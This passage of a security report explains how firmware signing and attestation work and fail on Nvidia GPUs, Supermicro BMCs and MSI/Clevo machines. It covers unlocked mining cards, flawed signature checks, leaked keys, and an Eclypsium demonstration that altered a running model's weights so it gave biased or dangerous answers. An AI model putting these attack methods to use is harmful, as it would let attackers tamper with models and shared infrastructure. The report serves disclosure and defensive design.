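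They also read every address in a 16-megabyte block of the H100's control registers, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 1,042 fields still returned values to the host. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell whether that is dangerous, because the company doesn't document what most of the registers do. In another test, they found that the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the accompanying information readable. An attacker could use that information to track the commands and might be able to change their order. The firmware was genuine and correctly signed, so no signature check would have revealed the problem. The researchers reported it to Nvidia, the only company that can change the GSP's side of the exchange.

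Owners can decline to install an update on their own machines, but they then miss its security fixes. They also cannot make the GPU reject the update if somebody else delivers it.

The argument about shared machines is strong, but it supports signature checks in general more than it supports a single signer. A GPU that required both the owner's signature and Nvidia's would keep out tenants and thieves just as well. It would be harder to run, though, because an owner who lost their key could no longer update the GPU.

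### An attestation check

Attestation gives customers some ability to check what they cannot inspect. On an H100, a check goes roughly as follows:

1. The customer's software sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU has to include it in the report, so an attacker can't replay an old one.
2. The software collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU: one for the key that signs the report and one for the chip's permanent identity. The other three come from the driver and lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case the driver has substituted a false one.
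3. It asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It verifies the signature on the report, which contains 64 measurement records with hashes of firmware and settings.
5. It downloads two signed lists of approved hashes from Nvidia, one for the driver's version and one for the version of the GPU's boot firmware, and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

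The key that signs the report depends on the firmware. The GPU derives it from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of the firmware, roughly

report key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements).

Different firmware should therefore produce a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the report key, and the software checks that the firmware identifier in that certificate matches the one in the report.

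Nvidia has a role at almost every step. It made the chip, signed the firmware, and runs the certificate authority, the revocation service and the server that supplies the approved hashes. It also wrote the checking software and offers to do the whole comparison for customers as an online service. Customers can run the comparison themselves, even on a machine with no internet connection, but Nertney warns that the revocation data on an offline machine may be out of date.

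Attestation still helps protect against everyone except Nvidia. A counterfeit GPU would fail because it has no identity key certified by Nvidia. The results also show whether secure boot is off or debugging is on. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key would normally fail too, unless the thief also had the key that signs the lists of approved hashes. That key has a separate certificate chain, but the protection depends on Nvidia keeping the two keys apart.

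Malicious firmware that Nvidia itself released would still pass verification. Nvidia could also send one customer a special list of approved hashes, and other customers would have no easy way to notice.

### Withdrawn and outdated firmware

The online status check also lets Nvidia warn customers about firmware it has already released. Each list of approved hashes depends on a certificate, which Nvidia can revoke or put on hold. Under the general standard for certificates, the issuer can later lift a hold, but other revocations are permanent. A hold therefore suits a release that Nvidia has withdrawn but may want to reinstate.

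NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the checking software can return, including a warning when a certificate's revocation reason is a hold. Version 2.0 of the format combined several certificate checks into a single true-or-false result. Version 3.0 reports the certificate's expiry date, status and revocation reason separately. It also records whether the status response was fresh, because an attacker on the network could otherwise replay a response from before the revocation.

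The GPU will still run the withdrawn firmware. A customer who sees the warning has to decide whether to go ahead, and one who does not use attestation may never find out that the firmware was withdrawn.

Firmware that is merely old is harder to catch because the checking software downloads the list for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw still matches its own list. Unless Nvidia has revoked that list or put it on hold, the customer has to notice that the version number is too low. Nertney says that attestation is meant partly to confirm the version. Customers therefore need to set their own minimum acceptable version and keep it up to date.

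The hardware's own limits on rollback are less clear. Nertney includes software rollback among the attacks that the H100's confidential computing is meant to resist. The external controller can reject revoked firmware in the flash memory, but the GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so installing an old driver also brings back old GSP firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver's message to the FSP has no separate field for a version number. If the FSP enforces a minimum version, it presumably reads the number from the signed image and compares it with a value stored in the chip.

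### BlueField cards and customers' keys

Nvidia's BlueField cards run their own operating systems. On models with secure boot, the fuses contain a hash of Nvidia's public key, and the permanent code uses it to verify the first firmware, much as on a GPU. After that firmware has loaded, a second set of keys determines which operating system may start. Customers can add their own keys to this set, a choice they do not have on the GPUs.

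The second set works like Secure Boot on an ordinary server. According to Nertney, a server's motherboard stores certificates in rewritable memory and halts if the operating system's loader does not match one of them. Manufacturers often install certificates from Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, before they sell the machine. BlueField customers can build a version of Linux, sign it with their own keys and run it on the card. If they also remove the other keys, the card should refuse operating systems signed by anyone else.

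| | H100 GPU | BlueField with secure boot |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the low-level firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Can the customer replace that firmware? | No | No |
| Can the customer choose the operating system on the device? | There is no customer operating system | Yes, by adding a key |

The customer does have control on BlueField, but it depends on Nvidia's firmware, which checks the customer's keys. Anyone who could sign and install malicious BlueField firmware could remove the check or ignore its result. Nvidia's ConnectX network cards don't run an operating system for the customer, so in this respect they are closer to the GPUs.

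BlueField also shows that Nvidia can let customers sign part of a device's software without giving up control of the rest. A GPU has no obvious equivalent of the customer's operating system, though. The closest is the resource manager on the GSP, which handles the GPU's memory and much of its security, so a customer who could replace it could also undermine the protections for other tenants.

### Where Nvidia keeps its keys

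Nvidia has published some information about the keys that identify its chips and almost none about the keys that sign its firmware. The two kinds of key are easy to confuse, but losing one would have very different effects from losing the other.

Every H100 has its own private identity key in its fuses. Nertney writes that Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one during manufacturing. If so, an intruder at Nvidia today could not steal the identity keys of GPUs already sold. Someone who extracted a key from a chip could impersonate only that chip. Customers have to trust that Nvidia destroyed the copies, since nobody can prove that none remain.

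Nvidia can't treat its firmware keys this way, because it needs them to sign every new release. It also needs to keep the certificate authority's keys for as long as it certifies new chips.

| Key | What a thief could do with it | What is public about its storage |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's identity key | Impersonate one GPU | In the chip's fuses, with other copies destroyed |
| Certificate authority keys | Make a fake GPU look genuine | Nothing |
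| Keys for the lists of approved hashes | Approve the hash of malicious firmware | Nothing |
| Firmware signing keys | Sign firmware that GPUs accept | Nothing about storage or approval |

Nvidia does not appear to have published whether it keeps its data-centre firmware keys in hardware security modules, how many people must approve a signature, or how it would replace a stolen key on GPUs already in use. It has described a second signature for its automotive firmware. The hackers who stole data from Nvidia in 2022 are not known to have obtained any firmware keys, but this is only weak evidence that the keys are well protected.

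In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt on 13 September 2026, Krohn (2026) explained that Nvidia had shipped two versions of each piece of firmware for the A100's chip, one using production keys and the other using test keys. The researchers guessed the test version's encryption key, which was a rearrangement of a well-known constant. This defeated the purpose of encrypting the firmware, which was to stop attackers from studying it, but it did not let anyone approve new firmware, because an encryption key cannot sign code. The guess is also weak evidence about how Nvidia looks after its production keys, because companies often take less care with test secrets.

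### The unlocked mining cards

The researchers were studying the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia launched in 2021 for mining Ethereum. It has the same chip as the A100, but Nvidia restricted its computing speed and limited it to 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory. Ethereum later stopped using mining, which made the cards nearly worthless until demand for AI hardware gave their owners a reason to remove the restrictions.

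Krohn's group installed the mining card's boot firmware on an engineering sample of the A100 and concluded that the firmware, rather than permanent damage or fuses, limited the card's speed and memory. After decrypting the test version of the code, they found a memory flaw in the Booter, the signed loader that Ampere GPUs use. They exploited the flaw to unlock 64 gigabytes of memory and, by their account, the card's full computing speed.

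Krohn describes no stolen signing key or forged signature in the attack. The GPU accepted the Booter because it was genuine Nvidia code, correctly signed with the right key. But the Booter also had to process data from the host, which the attackers controlled, and they used that data to make it misbehave. The acceptance rule covers only the code that a device loads, not the data that the code processes.

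KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) supports this reading. It reports on a June 2026 paper by Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University. According to KOCPC, Pry's method also ran Nvidia's signed loader and left the signing keys untouched. The loader failed to limit how much data it copied from the host, which let an attacker take control of a highly privileged processor. Pry and Krohn may well have used the same flaw, since both describe a memory overflow in a signed loader on the same chip. Unlike Krohn, KOCPC attributes the restrictions to fuses that the firmware reads and enforces. Either way, an attacker who controls that firmware can override them.

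Software to restore the cards' locked memory spread quickly. By 18 August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* described a public tool that raised the 8-gigabyte card to 64 gigabytes and the 10-gigabyte card to 40, without hardware changes. In November, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reported a separate physical attack on the chip's fuses, which Kate had disclosed to Nvidia before publishing.

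Unlike Lapsus$, the 2026 researchers didn't need Nvidia's cooperation to remove a mining card's limits, because they had found an exploitable mistake in code that Nvidia had already signed. This is still better for Nvidia than a stolen key, which would let a thief write new firmware for every matching device, because the attack depends on one flaw that Nvidia can fix in a new Booter. The fix protects a GPU only if the GPU also refuses the old Booter. On Ampere, the driver supplies the Booter, so anyone who controls the host could otherwise load the flawed version again.

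The researchers removed restrictions from mining cards they had bought, which harmed nobody's data. The same flaw could matter more on a rented A100, which has the same chip. KOCPC reports that the changes survived a card reset and a driver reinstallation. If a cloud customer could make similar changes to an A100, those changes might remain in place for the next customer, which signed firmware is supposed to prevent. An A100 has no confidential computing mode to detect them, although cutting the power completely might clear them.

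KOCPC extends the warning to confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell, but with much less evidence, because those chips no longer use the Booter. The code that replaced it could contain a similar mistake. Attestation might not reveal an attack that exploited such a mistake, because the report contains hashes of the firmware that the GPU loaded, and these would still be correct if an attacker took control of the firmware afterwards.

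## Server management controllers that accepted unauthorised firmware

Many baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from Supermicro, a large server maker, would install firmware that the company had never approved. An attacker did not need the signing key, because the BMC could verify a valid signature on genuine Supermicro code and then run different code. Supermicro needed three rounds of repairs, over more than a year, to fix this. The flaw was more basic than the one in Nvidia's mining cards, which researchers unlocked by exploiting a mistake in firmware that Nvidia had signed.

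### How the update check worked

Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team, which looks for flaws by attacking products, found the original problem. Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237, a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Binarly, a firmware security company, then studied the repair and found it incomplete. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes for Binarly what generally happens when an administrator uploads a new BMC image:

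1. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the uploaded image.
2. It reads a table in the uploaded image that lists the regions of the firmware, such as the kernel and the file system. It joins the signed regions end to end and computes one hash over them, usually with SHA-512.
3. It uses the public key, normally a 4,096-bit RSA key, to verify the signature against that hash. If they match, it installs the image.

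The cryptography was sound. The key came from the BMC and not from the image, so an attacker could not substitute a different one. The weak point was the table. If it lists the regions r₁ to rₙ, the BMC checks

Verify(K, H(r₁ ‖ r₂ ‖ … ‖ rₙ), signature)

where K is the public key, H the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". A valid signature shows that Supermicro approved those bytes in that order. It shows nothing about the rest of the image, and the image itself supplied the list. The check could therefore hash genuine code stored in a spare part of the image, while the BMC later ran malicious code from the usual place. It was rather like a customs inspection in which the sender chooses which boxes to open.

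The genuine table was in a signed region, so altering it should have changed the hash. But according to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), the software found the table by searching the image for a label, and it used the first table it found. An attacker could leave the genuine table intact and add a false one ahead of it. Supermicro's advisory on the later flaws similarly describes images that redirect the check to a fake table in an unsigned region.

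A table inside the image is presumably convenient because different boards and releases arrange their firmware differently, but it isn't necessary. Binarly found that another Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, had a fixed list of regions in the BMC's own software, which prevented this attack. However, the BMC chip's start-up firmware check was not enabled on that board, so someone with physical access could run untrusted firmware by rewriting the flash memory directly.

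### What the attacker needed

The attack requires administrator rights on the server's operating system or the BMC's web panel. Supermicro rated the severity of the two flaws that followed the original at 7.2 out of 10, describing the attack as simple and possible over a network but requiring high privileges.

A BMC's administrator already controls the server, so they mainly gain lasting access from a flaw like this. An administrator loses access when somebody changes the password, but malicious firmware stays in place and can create a new way in. An intruder who has taken over only the operating system gains even more, because the BMC's firmware survives when the operator wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. On a rented server, the malicious firmware could still be there for the next tenant.

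Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker without administrator rights could trick the real administrator into installing a doctored image. The administrator would have little reason to suspect it, since the BMC would report that the signature was valid.

### Three rounds of repairs

Supermicro's first repair restricted where the regions could be and which of them could count as signed, but it did not specify which table the check should use. Binarly made a false table that followed both rules but made the check skip a replaced bootloader, the program that starts the rest of the BMC's software. This vulnerability became CVE-2025-7937.

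Binarly also found that Supermicro used at least three versions of the check across its products. One version placed no restrictions on the table, a flaw that became CVE-2025-6198. Supermicro fixed both flaws, but Binarly bypassed both fixes (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*).

| Flaw | Disclosed | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The image supplied its own list of regions to hash |
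| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The repair restricted the list, but an attacker could still supply a false one |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | A separate version of the check had no restrictions on the list |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The list had to be in the right place, but the signature did not have to cover it |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The signature had to cover the start of the list, but not all of it |

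The fix for CVE-2025-7937 also removed the restrictions that the previous fix had added, and Ivanov does not explain why. The pattern suggests that Supermicro was blocking each sample image Binarly sent instead of making the check guarantee that the signature covers the table and everything the BMC will run.

The January 2026 repairs come much closer to that. One version of the check now requires the table that the BMC reads to be the same one that goes into the hash, so changing it makes the signature check fail. The other requires the hash to cover all the important parts of the image, whatever the table contains. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that the flaws were fixed. Binarly sells software that detects such flaws, so it has an interest in publicising them, but Supermicro confirmed each one.

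Supermicro's advisory lists nearly 100 products affected by CVE-2025-6198 and 33 affected by CVE-2025-7937, and some of the model names appear to belong to GPU servers. Binarly had already searched its own firmware collection and found hundreds of products with the flaws disclosed in January 2025. An operator who installed the versions recommended in autumn 2025 probably still had an exploitable firmware check until January 2026.

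Supermicro says it knows of no attacks that used CVE-2025-7937 or CVE-2025-6198. The official record for CVE-2025-12006 includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation as of January 2026 but rated the potential technical impact as "total". The lack of known attacks would be more reassuring if operators routinely examined their BMCs' firmware.

### Why better key custody would not have helped

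The acceptance rule at the start of the report depends on the device running the same image whose signature it checked. Supermicro's BMCs did not ensure this, so the attacker could reuse a signature that Supermicro had made for a genuine release. The attack would have worked just as well if Supermicro had kept its signing key offline in a hardware security module and required five people to approve every signature. Nothing suggests that anyone stole the key or that Supermicro looked after it badly.

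Replacing the key would not have solved the problem either, because an attacker could have taken the next genuine release signed with the new key and rearranged it in the same way. Only a better check could stop the attack, and the operator had to install it on every affected server. The update also went through the BMC. If malicious firmware was already running there, it could report a successful update without installing anything.

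Ivanov still recommends a new key because Supermicro signed the latest firmware with the same key as earlier releases, so the old images, with their flawed checks, still have valid signatures. An attacker who installed one could exploit the old flaw. On the two boards Ivanov tested, the new rules happen to prevent this because they reject the layout of older images. This protection is less dependable than proper anti-rollback because it could disappear if Supermicro allowed the old layout again.

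On the X13SEM-F board, the original check ran inside the BMC in an environment isolated from its main operating system. Supermicro put the new rules in the main operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them. Ivanov could see no clear reason for putting them there. The repaired check should still stop someone who has only a password for the web panel.

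Supermicro advertised a root of trust on the X13SEM-F, with another firmware check at start-up. That check covered only the bootloader, so Ivanov's altered kernel still ran.

Binarly had previously reported that some Supermicro boards used test keys to verify parts of the firmware at start-up. Supermicro's reply relied in part on the update check as a second safeguard, saying that additional logic authenticated the image with production keys. CVE-2025-6198 showed that this logic could also fail.

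Binarly advises administrators to compare the hash of a downloaded image with the one the vendor publishes. This would catch a rearranged image, because the published hash covers the whole file and not just the regions listed in a table. The check protects administrators from a bad download, but it does not stop an attacker who already has administrator access.

### Ways into a BMC

Other flaws can provide that access. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the same team's study of an AMI BMC firmware package common in data centres. AMI's fixes also appear in Nvidia's DGX release notes. Without the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

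Several of the flaws exposed login details. The BMC's response time depended on how much of a username was correct, which let an outsider work out valid names. With a valid name, the team could use a weakness known since 2013 in IPMI, a protocol for managing servers remotely, to get a hash of the user's password from the BMC, which they could then test guesses against on another computer. The firmware also encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them.

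Perhaps the most serious flaw was a memory error in the login code, which let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The BMC had none of the standard defences that modern operating systems use to make such errors hard to exploit, and the team found the exploit easy to write.

None of the flaws that Nvidia describes is in a signature check. They let someone into the BMC, while the Supermicro flaws let someone who is already in install firmware that stays. The distinction affects what an operator should do:

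| | Flaws in access control | Flaws in the signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | AMI, OpenBMC | Supermicro |
| What the attacker needs | Usually a network connection to the BMC | Administrator access, or a deceived administrator |
| What the attacker gains | Control of the BMC | Firmware that survives restarts and new passwords |
| Main defences | Isolated management networks, prompt updates | A sound check at every update and every start-up |

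The two kinds of flaw are most dangerous together, because a BMC with both could let an outsider install persistent firmware without a password. The AMI and Supermicro flaws were in different suppliers' code, so they do not directly form such a pair. Binarly reports that in 2025 CISA added an AMI BMC flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks.

AMI fixed the flaws that Nvidia found and coordinated updates with the companies that use its firmware. Nvidia also issued its own vulnerability numbers without waiting for AMI's, so that its customers could act sooner. It was trying to avoid the delay that occurs after AMI writes a fix, when each server maker has to build it into its own firmware, sign the result and distribute it.

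In September 2026, runZero, a network discovery company, disclosed more access flaws, this time in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to commercial BMC firmware. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) describes critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI that let attackers bypass authentication or raise their privileges. Anyone can inspect OpenBMC's code, which owners of Nvidia GPUs cannot do with their firmware, but this did not prevent the flaws. Like the earlier ones, they concern who may give the BMC commands, not whether a signature is valid.

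Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security checks, highlights a similar flaw in Nvidia's own DGX AI servers, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to Nvidia's advisory, the flaw let an attacker without a login run code and tamper with data. Eclypsium argues that an attacker could also add a lasting back door to the BMC's firmware, then control the models on the server, their training data and their results. This is plausible, but that control would depend on how the server protects its memory from the BMC and the host.

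### From the BMC to the GPUs

After taking over the BMC, Nvidia's researchers gained access to the host's operating system without a username or password. A BMC lets an administrator use the server's keyboard and screen remotely, and the team used this feature to change how the operating system started. Secure Boot was off on this machine. If it had been on, the team could have switched it off through the BMC, unless a password protected the boot settings.

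In another, more direct attack, the team disabled Secure Boot by changing a stored setting through the BMC, which could read and write the flash memory that holds the host's boot firmware. They did not have to alter any signed code, which supports Chhodavdia's warning about unauthenticated configuration files.

An attacker who controls the host can read any unencrypted weights and prompts in its memory and can load an old GPU driver along with its old firmware.

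The BMC can also deliver firmware to other devices without the host, as it does on DGX servers, so an attacker who controls it has much of the update authority over that server. Without the other devices' signing keys, the attacker is mostly limited to withholding fixes and installing old releases. But the attacker could hide a missing fix by making the BMC report that the update succeeded, and could install altered firmware on any device that does not check signatures.

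Servers built around Nvidia's HGX boards, which carry the GPUs, have a second management controller on the board, separate from the server's BMC. The BMC usually comes from the server's maker and the HGX board from Nvidia. Nvidia has disclosed a flaw that let an administrator of the BMC gain control of the HGX controller as well. An attacker who gained administrator access through a weakness in the server maker's BMC could then also take over equipment that Nvidia designed and maintains.

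The flaw removed a barrier protecting the GPUs, but it did not give the attacker Nvidia's signing key, and the GPUs would still have checked their own firmware. Even a server maker that followed every security recommendation for its own BMC would have needed Nvidia to fix this flaw. Nvidia, in turn, relied on the server maker to keep attackers off the BMC.

### Changing a model's answers from below

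An attacker who gets beneath the operating system could steal a model's weights or interrupt its work. In October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of a less obvious attack that changes the model's answers. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, on Eclypsium's website, that Nvidia was its partner in the project.

The researchers used an Nvidia platform and altered the model's weights remotely. The Taiwanese news article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a separate test, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

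A company can verify a model's files before loading them, just as a BMC verifies an image before installing it. Once the weights are in memory, however, a running program can change them. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the model the operator loaded and the one producing answers. The file on disk still has the right hash, so checking it again would not detect a change to the weights in memory.

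The account of the attack mentions no stolen signing key or forged firmware signature, and the attack would not need either. It requires the attacker to already control a component with enough privilege to write to the model's memory. An attacker could gain that control through a stolen firmware key, a flawed signature check like Supermicro's, or an ordinary break-in. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of what a privileged attacker can do than of how hard it is to gain that privilege.

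The examples probably exaggerate the likely uses in one respect, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may attract attention quickly. Small changes in work that people rarely check by hand seem more worrying. Eclypsium's report suggests that an attacker could bias a coding model towards insecure code, such as code with weak certificate checks. Users might then install the flaw on many other systems, and an investigator who found it would probably blame an ordinary model error.

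Although Nvidia was a partner, its spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block these attacks. Eclypsium maintains that the problem is not specific to Nvidia's hardware. Both can be correct, because confidential computing could block the attack but many operators may not use it. The write-up of the tests does not state whether such protections were on, which makes the result much harder to judge.

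Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform that checks the firmware of GPUs, BMCs and network equipment in AI data centres. In December 2025 it also joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings and that Eclypsium briefed CISA and the National Security Agency. The central claim does not depend much on Eclypsium's credibility, since a program that can write to a model's memory can change the model. The claim that users would notice nothing is harder to assess, because it depends on how large the change is and how closely the operator watches the model's answers.

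GPU attestation would not necessarily detect a change to a running model's weights, because the attestation report covers firmware and settings, not weights. An operator could regularly compare the weights in memory with the original file. But if the attacker controls the host, the comparison has to run somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

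## Leaked keys and a forgeable signature: MSI, Clevo and AMD microcode

Supermicro's management controllers accepted altered firmware even though nobody had stolen the company's signing key. The signature checks in machines from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, worked as designed, but the company's private keys became public. In March 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI and claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data, according to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*. The group demanded $4 million and began publishing the files after MSI did not pay.

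The files included private keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and private Intel Boot Guard keys for 166 products, according to Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023). Boot Guard checks a computer's boot firmware. Dark Reading gives the Boot Guard figure as 116, which differs by only one digit, so one of the two may be a misprint.

### Why MSI could not withdraw its keys

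Boot Guard applies the acceptance rule described at the start of the report, with two keys in a chain:

1. Code that Intel has signed runs first. It hashes the manufacturer's root public key and compares the result with fuses in the chipset.
2. The root key verifies a short file, the key manifest, which contains the hash of a second public key.
3. The second key verifies another file, the boot policy manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of boot firmware.
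4. If that block has the right hash, the processor runs it.

The private halves of both keys leaked. If the root key had stayed secret, MSI could have used it to sign a manifest naming a replacement for the second key. But anyone with the leaked root key can also sign a manifest, and the machine cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

MSI can create a new root key for future products, but the machines it has already sold will reject that key because their fuses contain the hash of the old one. An update cannot rewrite the hash because a blown fuse cannot be restored. If the hash has 256 bits and a blank fuse counts as 0, changing to a new hash would require resetting about 64 fuses from 1 to 0. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives the same explanation for why leaks from years ago still endanger devices in use. The fuses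 are permanent by design, because an attacker who could rewrite them could install their own key. An owner can fully fix the problem only by replacing the part that contains the fuses, usually the motherboard.

An attacker with the keys still needs a way to write to the machine's flash memory. Bud Broomhead, who runs a device security company, told Dark Reading that the threat was relatively low because exploiting the keys takes several steps. Binarly examined all the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had implanted malicious code during the breach. That search covered official releases, so it could not reveal firmware signed with a leaked key and installed on a few chosen machines.

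The MSI leak affected other companies too, because the files contained an Intel debugging key that Binarly also found in ASUS source code and on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. Anyone with the key can unlock debugging over USB on parts of the platform that the manufacturer controls. Binarly had also found Intel and Supermicro devices using a Boot Guard key from a 2022 leak at a Lenovo manufacturer. It first guessed that Intel might be generating keys for its customers, but later reported that Intel had distributed keys with its sample code and manufacturers had used them in real products.

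### Clevo's update package

Clevo, which makes laptops that other brands sell, leaked its Boot Guard keys by including them in a firmware update package, along with user manuals and internal tools. Thierry Laurion reported the possible leak to Binarly in March 2025.

To find out which products used the keys, Binarly derived the public keys from the leaked private ones and searched its firmware collection for them. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* lists 15 matching firmware images, mostly for Gigabyte laptops, the newest from February 2025. Clevo has reportedly withdrawn the package but had announced no remedy by October, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). Withdrawing the package does not help much, because anyone who downloaded it earlier still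 has the keys.

Clevo could hardly have made this mistake if its keys had never left a hardware security module. Binarly's list includes no servers, and Google told the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, that Google's cloud infrastructure does not use this firmware.

### PKfail and other test keys

In the case known as PKfail, manufacturers shipped products with a test Platform Key that they should have replaced. The Platform Key is the highest key in Secure Boot. Its holder can authorise new key exchange keys, whose holders can change the lists of allowed and forbidden software.

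AMI included a test Platform Key in the sample firmware it gave manufacturers and expected them to replace it with their own. The certificate's name contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found test keys like this in more than 10% of the firmware images it examined, which dated from 2012 to 2024, and listed almost 850 affected devices. One of the private keys had appeared on GitHub in a file encrypted with a four-character password.

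Researchers had publicly reported the problem in 2016. In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes updates for many manufacturers, began searching firmware for the warning words, but the search missed keys inside compressed files. The machines did not check for the warning, and according to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), nothing in the firmware prevented a manufacturer from shipping a key with that label.

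PKfail affected servers. Binarly found one of the keys in both gaming laptops and server motherboards, and Fujitsu told the CERT Coordination Center that its affected products were data-centre servers. Supermicro's *PKFAIL* (2024) states that all the company's boot firmware from before 2017 had the problem, and that "human error" left it in a few releases until December 2023. The conference slides *PKfail* (2024) report that people who uploaded firmware to Binarly's free checking service also found test keys on cash machines and voting machines.

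Unlike a Boot Guard key, the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory, so an owner can replace it. AMI (2025) announced a patch, made with Microsoft, for Windows machines already in use. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware among that year's releases. This is good evidence that manufacturers have stopped shipping the keys, though it does not show how many owners have updated older machines.

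The test keys on Supermicro's BMCs may be harder to replace. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* found one labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in the firmware of one server and of 25 other series. The key is probably also in the BMC chip's one-time programmable memory, but Binarly could not confirm this without the hardware. Binarly had not found the private key in circulation. Supermicro declined to treat the report as a security issue.

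| Case | Where the device stores the key or its hash | Evidence on servers | Can the owner replace the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | Fuses | Binarly names Supermicro among the vendors hit, but the processor families are mainly for PCs | No |
| Clevo | Fuses | Known devices are laptops | No |
| PKfail | Rewritable memory | Fujitsu and Supermicro confirmed | Yes |
| Supermicro BMC test key | Probably one-time memory | All known devices are servers | Unclear |

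### Replacing a key when the design allows it

A hash in a chip's fuses cannot be changed, so the manufacturer can burn in the hashes of spare keys at the factory and give each key a revocation bit. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that AMD's EPYC Milan server processor has revocation bits for three of AMD's keys. The processor stores each bit in three separate places, so that one faulty fuse does not revoke a good key or restore a bad one.

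Spare keys also add risk, because a chip that accepts several is only as secure as the least protected one. The start-up code on Supermicro's BMCs tries three keys in turn and continues if any of them verifies the signature, so a single test key is enough to defeat the check.

Raising the minimum version protects against a flawed release but does little against a stolen key, because the thief can sign new firmware with any version number. Once the chip has revoked the stolen key, raising the minimum version helps again by stopping an attacker from reinstalling old releases signed with keys the chip still trusts.

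Block lists are more flexible than fuses because updates can keep adding to them until memory runs out, but those additions may not reach every machine. In July 2024 Microsoft published additions to Secure Boot's list of forbidden software, but the UEFI Forum, the industry group behind Secure Boot, left them out of its own copy. Matrosov and Pagani report that for about six months, machines that relied on the Forum's list did not block software with a publicly known flaw.

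### An example with 100,000 devices

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 accelerators, each with four key slots. At the factory it burned in the hashes of keys A, B, C and D. It signs every release with A and keeps the other private keys offline in separate places. A thief then copies A. The manufacturer could respond like this:

1. It signs a new release and a new recovery image with B, which every device already accepts.
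2. It installs them on 1,000 devices and restarts those devices to check that they work.
3. It sends the release to all the other devices it can reach.
4. Each device burns the revocation bit for A, but only after starting successfully from firmware signed with B.
5. Operators use attestation to find devices that have not finished.

The order matters because a device that revoked A before step 3 would reject the only firmware it had. The recovery image also needs the new signature, or a device that later failed to start could not repair itself.

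Suppose 2,000 of the devices are in warehouses, have new owners or are on networks that never receive updates. If one update in a thousand leaves a device unusable, the manufacturer loses 98 of the remaining 98,000, worth about $2.9 million at $30,000 each. If a mistake disabled 2% of devices, the trial in step 2 would limit the loss to 20 devices instead of 1,960. These potential losses give a manufacturer some reason to delay revocation, especially if it has no evidence that anyone has used the stolen key.

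The 2,000 offline devices still accept key A. An operator who finds one in a warehouse should update it on an isolated network before putting it into service. If the thief reaches it first, they can install their own firmware, and in some designs that firmware could burn the revocation bits for B, C and D so that the device accepts only the stolen key.

If key A is stolen, the authority to replace it has to come from something the thief does not have, such as a hash already in the fuses or a separate offline key. If A could sign a message naming its own replacement, the thief could sign one too, naming a key of their own. Both messages would pass the check, and the device would accept whichever arrived first. Having A sign for its replacement is reasonable for a routine change of keys, when nobody else has A.

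The manufacturer can repeat the process twice more. After that only D remains, and if D were stolen, the manufacturer would be in the same position as MSI.

### How Google forged AMD's microcode updates

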